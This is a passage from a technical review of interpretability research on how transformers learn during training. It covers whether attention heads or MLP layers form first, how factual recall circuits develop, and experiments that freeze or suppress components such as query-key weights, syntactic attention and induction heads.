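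Patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 were an exception and were worse than those of an untrained model. The reference model then attended mostly to words that indicate the type of attribute, such as "habitation", and little to the name. This helped it predict a plausible city, but not the right one. Early specialisation in attention can therefore slow the learning of facts.

Attention from the answer's position to the name then rose throughout the plateau. First-layer attention that collects the parts of a name at its last token, another part of the recall circuit, formed much sooner, within a few hundred steps. Zucchet and colleagues suspect that this early formation is specific to their data, where knowing the full name also helps to predict the next sentence template.

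They note that these attention measurements are only correlational and ignore the value vectors. The replacement experiment is better evidence because they changed the attention and observed the effect on learning, though they used only one random seed.

### Whether attention has to come first

Zucchet and colleagues conclude that attention circuits for recall emerge before MLP layers form their associations. Their explanation is that an MLP layer gets a poor training signal until attention connects the answer to the name. Let i be the position just before the answer and j the last token of the name. In the notation used earlier for gradients, the error at i reaches the MLP layer at j through a later head roughly as

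Aᵢⱼ(W_O W_V)ᵀUᵀeᵢ.

If the head spreads its attention evenly over 100 tokens, Aᵢⱼ is 0.01, and the MLP layer gets an equally strong signal at 99 other positions, at most of which it can learn only irrelevant associations. If the head puts half of its attention on the name, the signal there is 50 times as strong. Adam could compensate for a small signal, but it doesn't distinguish the name's position from the others.

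This explains why storing facts would be slow before the attention has formed, but storing them would still be possible, as Zucchet and colleagues acknowledge. For example, a head with evenly spread attention could still pass on the name if the name's value vectors were large.

Attention also depends on what the model has stored. As shown earlier, a position gains attention only if copying from it improves the prediction more than copying from the average position. The name can't help predict "Cairo" until some component links the two, at least weakly. So weak associations were probably forming during the plateau, while attention to names was rising. If so, attention and storage developed together, much like the parts of the induction circuit that speed one another up. Zucchet and colleagues didn't measure what the MLP layers had stored at that point, so their results don't show when the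 first associations formed.

The borrowed patterns also depend on the reference model's MLP layers, because its later heads calculate their queries and keys from a residual stream that those layers have already written to. Supplying the patterns therefore supplies some of what the MLP layers have learned.

A cleaner test of the order would also start with trained MLP layers and let the attention learn. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) comes closest. It froze a small model's MLP layer after that layer had learned the facts, then trained the query-key weights on a new recall task. However, the attention had also been training while the MLP layer learned those facts.

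### New facts with the same attention

Once the recall circuit exists, the model can use it for people it hasn't seen before. Zucchet and colleagues trained some models on part of the population first and then on everyone. With 128,000 people, a model trained this way reached 95% accuracy. A model trained on 83,000 people for the whole run learned almost all of their attributes, but its accuracy over the full population was only 63%. The model trained in two stages must therefore have learned many of the remaining people quickly. Having some people appear more often than others also helped, by shortening the plateau.

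When a trained model learned about new people, it lost much of its knowledge of the old ones within a few hundred steps, but its attention patterns hardly changed. A small MLP without attention showed the same kind of forgetting when it learned new pairs of names and values. In this setting, attention stays stable while the contents of the MLP layers keep changing.

Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, found a similar division of labour in models trained to memorise random 100-bit sequences, some of which appeared far more often than others. Halfway through training, they replaced all the sequences with new ones, which the models learned faster than the first set. They then combined the attention weights from the end of training with the MLP weights from just before the switch. This hybrid recalled the old sequences better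 than chance, although the final model had forgotten them. The MLP weights therefore held information about particular sequences, and the later attention weights could still retrieve some of it.

These models started storing sequences before they had good attention. They memorised the most frequent sequences first, but only after many repetitions. In the 12-layer models, a sequence that was ten times rarer needed only about a fifth as many presentations to be memorised. In one-layer models, new sequences were also easier to store with attention from later in training, even when only the MLP weights could change. Models with no working attention failed to learn the sequences, but this doesn't show that specialised heads must form first, because even an untrained head passes on an average of the context.

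Nguyen and colleagues cite the biography study as showing that attention circuits develop before MLP layers begin to store facts. Both studies better support the weaker claim that MLP layers store facts much faster once the attention is suitable. *What Should Data Teach?* (2026) reports a compatible result for a 350-million-parameter model, which acquired memories better later in training when early training was aimed at circuits.

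### Component roles in OLMo-7B

In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) studied factual recall in OLMo-7B, a much larger model trained on ordinary text. It has 32 layers, each with 32 attention heads and one MLP. The researchers examined 40 snapshots, taken every 5,000 steps from 20 to 838 billion tokens of training, and the finished model, which had trained on about 2.7 trillion tokens.

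The test covered 160 facts across ten relations, such as a country's capital and a film's director. For facts about places and similar categories, the model first ranked the correct answer highest in 80% of cases at 104 billion tokens. For facts with a person's name as the answer, it reached 80% at 293 billion. The subjects and answers in the second group are also much rarer. They appear about 2,000 times each on average in the text that was searched, compared with 92,000 times in the first group. Hakimi and colleagues chose only facts that the finished model answers with confidence, so some of the rise in accuracy is due to the selection.

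To find the components involved in predicting each token, Hakimi and colleagues started from the output and traced contributions backwards through the model, keeping only those above a threshold. They then gave each head and MLP layer a role according to how often it appeared in these traces:

| Role | Tokens that count | Averaged over |
|---|---|---|
| General | The whole sentence | All facts |
| Entity | The subject and the answer | All facts |
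| Relation-answer | The answer | The facts of one relation |
| Fact-answer | The answer | One fact |

A head gets a role if it appears in more than 10% of the relevant traces, and an MLP layer gets one if it appears in more than 90%. A component that qualifies as general gets no other role, and a component that qualifies for no role counts as deactivated.

Between 20 billion tokens and the end of training, the number of active heads rose from 113 to 423 of 1,024. General heads increased from 94 to 233, relation-answer heads from 8 to 78, and fact-answer heads from 11 to 99. The share of general heads among active heads fell from 83% to 55%. Hakimi and colleagues conclude that heads first take on broad roles and later specialise, although general heads also increased the most in number.

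These roles differ from head specialisation as measured by attention patterns. A previous-token head has a very specific function, but it would count as general if it contributed to predictions throughout the sentence. An induction head could count as deactivated because the prompts contain little repetition. The rise from 113 to 423 is therefore an increase in the number of heads contributing to these predictions, and some of those heads may have formed earlier with other functions.

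### Turnover among heads and MLP layers

Fact-answer heads changed the most, according to Hakimi and colleagues. Even at the last snapshot before the finished model, the overlap with the final set of fact-answer heads was only 0.2 on the Jaccard index. But that snapshot is at 838 billion tokens, so almost 1.9 trillion tokens of training separate the two sets. The chance of keeping a role from one snapshot to the next is better evidence of turnover:

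| Current role | Heads | MLP layers |
|---|---|---|
| General | 95% | 93% |
| Entity | 45% | No such layers |
| Relation-answer | 72% | 87% |
| Fact-answer | 48% | No such layers |
| Deactivated | 96% | No such layers |

Nearly a third of fact-answer heads had deactivated by the next snapshot. Entity heads were slightly less likely to keep their role, but there were few of them. This turnover concerns which heads participate in factual recall, so it is a separate result from the changes in attention patterns that Xu found among induction heads.

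Most of the 32 MLP layers remained general, but some became relation-answer layers around snapshots 7 and 8, at about 146 and 167 billion tokens. Between the first and tenth snapshots, layers changed from general to relation-answer 12 times and in the opposite direction seven times, a net shift of only five.

Such a change doesn't necessarily mean that a layer has learned something about the relation. For example, an MLP layer that appears in 92% of all traces and 95% of traces for answers about capital cities would count as general. If its overall share fell to 88% while its share for capital cities stayed the same, it would become a relation-answer layer, even though its contribution to the answers hadn't changed.

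### Comparing a head with a whole MLP layer

Hakimi and colleagues suggest that MLP layers may be a stable backbone that refines what the more changeable heads provide. They caution that the high threshold for MLP layers may make them look more general than they are, and that a larger unit is more likely to count as general because it combines many smaller parts. They didn't have the computing resources to analyse individual neurons.

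If MLP layers hold about two thirds of the parameters, as in a standard transformer, one MLP layer in a model with 32 heads per layer has about 64 times as many weights as one head. In an invented example, an MLP layer has 64 parts, each of which contributes to a random 5% of tokens. No part would be classed as general, even at the 10% threshold for heads. But if the layer is counted as contributing whenever at least one part does, it contributes to 1 − 0.95⁶⁴, or about 96%, of tokens, and so passes the 90% threshold for MLP layers although every part is specialised.

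Treating an MLP layer as a single unit can also hide changes among its neurons. If one group of neurons stops contributing to facts about capital cities and another takes over, the layer's role stays the same, whereas if one attention head takes over from another, the roles of both heads change. Attention would probably look more stable too if all 32 heads in a layer were grouped into a single unit.

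Even without any regrouping, the evidence that MLP layers are more stable depends on which heads are compared. General heads were slightly more likely than general MLP layers to keep their role. Hakimi and colleagues counted 3,461 role changes for heads and 124 for MLP layers, or about 3.4 per head and 3.9 per MLP layer. The average for heads is low because most were deactivated and stayed that way. Among active heads, roughly a fifth changed role at each snapshot, compared with about a tenth of MLP layers, but the differences in size and threshold between heads and MLP layers could account for this.

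The claim that MLP layers settle from the middle of the model onwards is also doubtful. Hakimi and colleagues write that role changes are nearly absent there, but their layer-by-layer counts show dozens in that half of the model.

### Why stable roles don't date MLP features

The first snapshot, at 20 billion tokens, comes too late to show which component formed first. By then, OLMo-7B already had 113 heads that took part in factual recall, and it ranked the correct official language among its top ten predictions for every country tested. Induction heads had probably formed too, since Xu found them by this point in all three of the smaller models described earlier, including OLMo 1B, but nobody has determined when they formed in OLMo-7B.

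A role that stays the same from 20 billion tokens onwards could have begun at any earlier time. It might not even require learning, because an untrained MLP layer also adds a vector to the residual stream, and the tracing method could include that vector if it is large enough. Hakimi and colleagues didn't analyse the untrained model, so there is no baseline for how general the MLP layers look before training.

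The roles also don't describe what a layer has stored. Accuracy on facts with personal names didn't reach 80% until 293 billion tokens, so the model was still learning many of these facts while most of its MLP layers counted as general. If MLP layers store the facts, their contents must have changed a great deal during that time. Similarly, in the biography experiments, a model could learn about new people and forget old ones mainly through changes in its MLP layers.

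The analysis could start earlier, because OLMo-7B's checkpoints go back to initialisation and the early ones are 2 billion tokens apart. To compare formation dates, researchers would also have to divide the MLP layers into groups of neurons about the size of a head and use the same threshold for heads and neuron groups. The tracing method doesn't work on Pythia's parallel layers, so they couldn't check the results directly against the features dated with crosscoders in those models.

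## Freezing or suppressing one component during training

Better formation dates would still not show whether one component depends on another. Suppose an attention head forms at 2 billion tokens and an MLP feature at 4 billion. The feature may form later because it uses information that the head supplies. The two may also be unrelated, with the feature forming later only because the property it responds to is rare in the text. Or the head may have delayed the feature by predicting the same tokens first, leaving less error to learn from.

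Removing the head from the finished model doesn't answer the question either. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023; not the Chen of the noise-token experiment) point out that this test shows what a trained model relies on, not what it needed in order to learn. A component can help another one form and then become useless.

To test whether one component depends on another to form, researchers have to change the training run. Clamping, smeared keys and the borrowed attention patterns in the biography experiments all gave a model part of a circuit early. Researchers can instead freeze one component at its random starting weights, or penalise what it does, and see what the rest of the model still learns.

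### Three transformers with frozen parts

Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, compared a standard Llama-style transformer with three variants:

- **Frozen-QK** keeps the query-key weights at their random starting values and trains everything else. A head's attention still depends on the text and can change during training, because the vectors that the head compares change.
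- **Frozen-MLP** keeps all the weights in the MLP layers at their starting values and trains the attention layers and embeddings.
- **MixiT** replaces the attention shares with a fixed random matrix. Each position always receives the same mixture of positions, whatever the text says, so no head can learn where to attend.

In the retrieval task, the model sees up to 30 pairs of a key and a value, then sees one key again and must give its value. The repeated induction task requires the model to apply the induction rule up to 16 times in a row. In the memorisation task, the model must learn 262,144 random pairs, each worth 9 bits. The last two rows give the loss on ordinary text in nats, so lower is better.

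| | Standard | Frozen-QK | Frozen-MLP | MixiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 100% | 97.0% | 100% | 11.2% |
| Repeated induction | 99.99% | 96.7% | 99.9% | 48.6% |
| Memorisation | 100% | 69% | 19% | 67% |
| Bits memorised per trained parameter | 2.98 | 2.25 | 1.13 | 2.18 |
| Loss on Wikipedia | 2.78 | 3.07 | Not given | 3.73 |
| Loss on educational web text | 3.05 | 3.16 | Not given | 4.08 |

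On the web text, Frozen-QK gave the correct token about 90% as much probability as the standard model did, on geometric average. The figure was about 75% on Wikipedia. For MixiT, it was below 40% on both datasets. MixiT also did no better than guessing on the retrieval task. The number of pairs varied from 1 to 30, so picking one of the listed values at random would be right about 13% of the time.

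### Induction heads with frozen query-key weights

Induction heads form in Frozen-QK. In a two-layer model trained on retrieval, Dong and colleagues show a first-layer head that attends to the previous token and a second-layer head that attends to the correct value. They show these patterns for one example, but it is unlikely to be an exception because the model reached 97% accuracy. As the number of pairs increased, accuracy fell sooner than in the standard model.

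The formula for attention scores shows how this is possible. The product M = W_QᵀW_K is random and fixed here. At the second A in the sequence A B … A, the induction head compares A's vector x with the mark m that the previous-token head wrote at B, and the score is xᵀMm. Ordinary training can raise this score by changing M. With M frozen, the previous-token head can learn value and output weights that write a mark close to Mᵀx. The score is then about xᵀMMᵀx, the squared length of Mᵀx, which is positive and usually much larger than the score for an unrelated mark. Dong and colleagues didn't check whether their model does exactly this.

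They also prove that one attention layer with frozen random query-key weights and a trained MLP layer can approximate any continuous function of the preceding text, for inputs within a bounded range. The proof sets no limit on the number of heads and doesn't show that training would find the right weights. The proof fails for MixiT because a fixed mixture of positions can't depend on whether two tokens match.

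The slow start of the query-key weights therefore doesn't have to delay a head's formation, because changes elsewhere in the model can organise its attention. Frozen-QK's query-key weights never change, so dating its heads by how similar these weights are to their final values would give step 0.

### What MLP layers learn when attention can't specialise

MixiT memorised almost as many pairs as Frozen-QK, although none of its heads could specialise. Larger versions of both models memorised all the pairs. MixiT also learned to add ten-digit numbers without error, and it classified restaurant and business reviews as positive or negative slightly more accurately than the standard model (92.6% against 90.6%). MLP layers can therefore store associations and combine information from several positions without specialised heads, as long as something mixes the positions.

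This limits what one can conclude from the biography experiments, where MLP layers seemed to need suitable attention before they could store facts efficiently. Those models had to find a name within a longer text. In the memorisation task, the model receives a key and gives its value, so it has nothing to search for. Whether MLP layers depend on specialised heads probably varies with how hard the relevant information is to find.

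Freezing the MLP layers did the most damage to memorisation. It halved the number of trained parameters, but this doesn't fully explain the damage, because the model also stored only half as much per trained parameter as the model with frozen query-key weights (Frozen-QK). Its accuracy of 19% was still far above chance (0.2%), so other parts of the model stored some pairs. Freezing the query-key weights removed only 8% of the trained parameters but lowered accuracy by 31 percentage points. Dong and colleagues conclude that MLP layers do most of the memorising, with help from trained attention.

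Frozen-MLP's perfect retrieval shows that induction doesn't depend on anything the MLP layers learn, which agrees with the results from attention-only models. However, these accuracies are from the end of training, so they don't show whether induction heads form earlier or later when the MLP layers can't learn. Without a language-modelling result, it is also unclear how such a model would develop on ordinary text.

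The balance between attention and MLP layers can be quite different when the model is trained on a single label for each sequence. In *Towards Understanding Self-Pretraining for Sequence Classification* (2026), freezing all attention weights made little difference on most tasks and improved the classification of small images, but the model did need to train its attention on Pathfinder, another image task. Freezing the MLP layers as well usually reduced performance.

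### Syntactic attention and grammar in BERT

Chen and colleagues started with a case in which the timing does suggest a dependence. They trained BERT, a transformer that predicts hidden words from the text on both sides, and tracked heads that specialise in grammatical relations. For example, in "builds ugly nests", one head may connect "ugly" with "nests" and another "nests" with "builds". To score this syntactic attention, they chose the best head for each relation and counted how often that head attended most strongly to the right word.

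In all three of their runs, the score jumped at the start of a steep fall in the loss, which lasted from about step 20,000 to step 30,000. During the same fall, but after the jump, the model began to improve rapidly on a grammar test. The test asks it to choose between sentences such as "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". Each step covers 131,072 tokens, so the fall took place between about 2.6 and 3.9 billion tokens. (The paper's own token counts are a thousand times too low.)

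To test the dependence, Chen and colleagues added a term to the loss:

L = L_prediction + λ Σ (max A_ij + max A_ji).

The sum covers all pairs of grammatically linked words i and j, and each maximum is the largest attention share that any head gives to that link. A positive λ suppresses syntactic attention and a negative one encourages it. The table shows averages over three runs:

| Syntactic attention | Loss, step 100,000 | Grammar, step 100,000 | Loss, step 300,000 | Grammar, step 300,000 |
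|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.77 | 74% | 1.55 | 75% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 1.76 | 62% |
| Suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% | 1.55 | 76% |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 74% | 2.17 | 77% |

When syntactic attention was permanently suppressed, the sudden improvement in grammar didn't occur. This is much better evidence than the order of the two jumps that grammatical ability depends on syntactic attention. Chen and colleagues call syntactic attention necessary for that ability, but that is too strong a claim for these scores. The suppressed model still scored 62 to 67%, where guessing would give 50%, so it had learned some grammar by other means.

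More syntactic attention didn't clearly improve grammar either. The model encouraged to develop it had grammar scores within the margin of error of the ordinary model's, but its loss was far higher. Across 25 BERT models trained with different random seeds, Chen and colleagues found no correlation between syntactic attention and grammar. They suggest that a model needs only a certain amount of syntactic attention, which would explain why suppressing it does harm even though they found no correlation.

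The penalty may also affect more than syntax. Grammatically linked words are often next to each other, so the penalty discourages attention to neighbouring words in general. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the true cause could be a pattern closely related to syntactic attention. Penalising attention to equally close but grammatically unrelated words would help separate the effects of syntax and proximity, but they report no such control.

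### Temporary suppression

Suppressing syntactic attention for the first 3,000 steps lowered the loss at step 100,000 by a small but statistically significant 0.02 nats. It also made syntactic attention jump earlier and to a higher level. By step 300,000, the advantage in loss had disappeared.

The effect depended on when the suppression stopped. Under suppression, the loss started to fall faster at about step 6,000, earlier than in the ordinary model. Chen and colleagues attribute this to an alternative strategy that uses more distant words and pays less attention to word order and grammar. Syntactic attention still developed if they lifted the penalty well before this point, but it never jumped if they lifted it well afterwards. The models were worst when they lifted it while the alternative strategy was forming.

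Syntactic attention therefore helps the model learn grammar but competes with another useful way of predicting words. Formation dates from an ordinary training run would show only the benefit to grammar, because the alternative strategy is hard to notice in such a run. Chen and colleagues measured attention and predictions but not the MLP layers, so a change in those layers could be part of either strategy.

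### Pretraining without a reward for copying

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, suppressed induction heads in a one-billion-parameter language model by leaving out of the loss every token that the model could have predicted by copying. In "The cat sat on the mat. The cat sat", the second "cat" and the second "sat" would be left out. This removed 31.7% of the tokens from the loss. The model used Pythia's architecture and settings and was trained on 41.7 billion tokens.

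The method removes the reward for successful copying but still penalises failed copying. If the second "The cat" continues with "slept", that token counts towards the loss, so copying "sat" would raise it. This may explain why six of the ten heads with the strongest induction attention lowered the probability of the token they should have copied, compared with two of ten in an ordinary model.

The suppression worked, but not completely. In the ordinary model, 12 of the 128 heads suddenly reached an average of more than 80% attention on the induction target. In the modified model, only one head did, and its rise took about 1,800 steps. At step 5,000, the ordinary model continued repeated random sequences correctly 93.7% of the time and the modified model 13.3%. A model that ignored the same number of tokens chosen at random reached 93.5%, so having fewer training examples didn't cause the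 modified model's low score.

Şahin and colleagues then tested 34 tasks in which the model has to infer a rule from five examples, such as continuing "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt" with "Cairo". The modified model averaged 19.5% accuracy and the ordinary model 20.6%. When none of the examples contained the right answer, so that copying couldn't help, the modified model scored 22.1% and the ordinary model 15.1%. In that case, both models started to improve at similar times.

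Function-vector heads still developed in the modified model, and removing them still harmed these tasks. Yin and Steinhardt had left open whether such heads could form without induction heads. The new result makes it unlikely that they depend strongly on induction heads, but a weaker dependence is possible because some induction attention remained. The main comparison uses one run of each model, though two further seeds and a pair of models with 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends.

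Part of the remaining induction attention may come from the random starting weights. Şahin and colleagues took the output of an early layer at training step 5,000, which included information about previous tokens, and inserted it into an untrained model. The strongest induction score in the untrained model's later layers rose from 0.076 to 0.122. The heads that responded most were also among the strongest induction heads at the end of ordinary training.

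Şahin and colleagues also describe work by Wang and Murfet (2026), who changed how much individual tokens counted in the training of a three-million-parameter language model. By choosing which tokens to reweight, they could speed up, delay or prevent the formation of induction heads. Neither study reports when MLP features formed. Models with early, late and missing induction heads would be well suited to testing whether the timing of MLP features changes too.

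### MLP layers that affect when heads specialise

Some of the best evidence that MLP layers influence when attention develops comes from slowing, rather than freezing, part of the attention during training. In *Learning Less Is More*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 20-layer model with 270 million parameters on 2.5 billion tokens. Early in training, they cut the learning rate of the query-key weights in the upper ten layers to a quarter. They restored the usual rate once heads in the lower layers had begun to attend to earlier copies of the current token.

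The lower heads reached that point after 3% of training with or without the change. Upper attention became sharply concentrated at 20% of training instead of 3%. The final perplexity (the exponential of the loss) improved from 26.8 to 26.3 on average over three runs, while halving the learning rate for the whole model worsened it to 31.4. Zhu and colleagues conclude that upper heads normally specialise too soon, while the information they read from the residual stream is still changing. But their threshold for the lower heads was an average of only 0.5% of attention on the earlier copy, so reaching it shows that copying-related attention had begun, not that induction heads had formed.

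With gated MLP layers, the improvement in perplexity from slowing the upper heads shrank from 0.59 to 0.11 or 0.05, depending on the type of gate. A gated MLP layer multiplies two transformed versions of its input, so both have to be large before the layer writes much to the residual stream. With gating, attention in the upper layers was also less concentrated at 3% of training, and the MLP layers there wrote only about half as much to the residual stream.

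Zhu and colleagues attribute this to large early MLP outputs, which make attention scores grow quickly, before the features that the heads compare have settled. Each of these comparisons between designs used a single pair of runs. If the explanation is right, MLP layers can affect when heads specialise even before the MLP layers have learned anything recognisable. It would also add to the differences between Pythia, whose MLP layers have no gate, and Llama-style models such as OLMo 1B.

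### When another component takes over

A model that cannot use one mechanism for a task may learn another that it would not otherwise use. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Competing Learning in Hybrid Architectures*, observed this in small models that combine attention layers with recurrent layers, which carry information through the text in a fixed-size memory. The models had to repeat a string of five digits after a gap of 64 or 8,192 blank tokens. In ordinary training, the recurrent layers learned most of this task.

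When Shen and colleagues froze the recurrent layers partway through training, the attention layers' contribution rose sharply and their gradients grew to about ten times the usual size. After the recurrent layers were unfrozen, the attention layers kept performing the task and improved further if the freeze had begun before step 125, but lost ground to the recurrent layers again if it had begun later. Shen and colleagues explain that whichever layers learn a function first reduce the error that would train the others.

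Attention performs this retrieval when the recurrent layers are frozen but not in ordinary training, so the frozen runs alone would be misleading. Frozen-QK likewise shows that a transformer can form induction heads without training its query-key weights, but those weights may still matter in a standard model. Similarly, the suppressed BERT model may have learned grammar through a strategy that ordinary BERT hardly uses.

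A failure to learn is also hard to interpret, because the model might have succeeded with more training. In *Understanding the Staged Dynamics of Transformers in Learning Latent Structure* (2025), freezing a layer after an early stage of learning substantially delayed the next stage. With early freezing, some models hadn't reached a later stage when training stopped after 1,000 passes through the data. We can't tell from such a run alone whether the later stage required the frozen layer to keep learning or would only have taken longer.

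The most direct test for MLP layers would be to freeze them in a language model until induction heads had formed, then let them train and compare when their features form with when they form in an ordinary run. Dong and colleagues suggest gradual unfreezing schedules of this kind as future work. However, while the MLP layers are frozen, the attention heads might memorise bigrams and other common sequences, as they do in attention-only models, which would leave the MLP layers with less to learn than usual.
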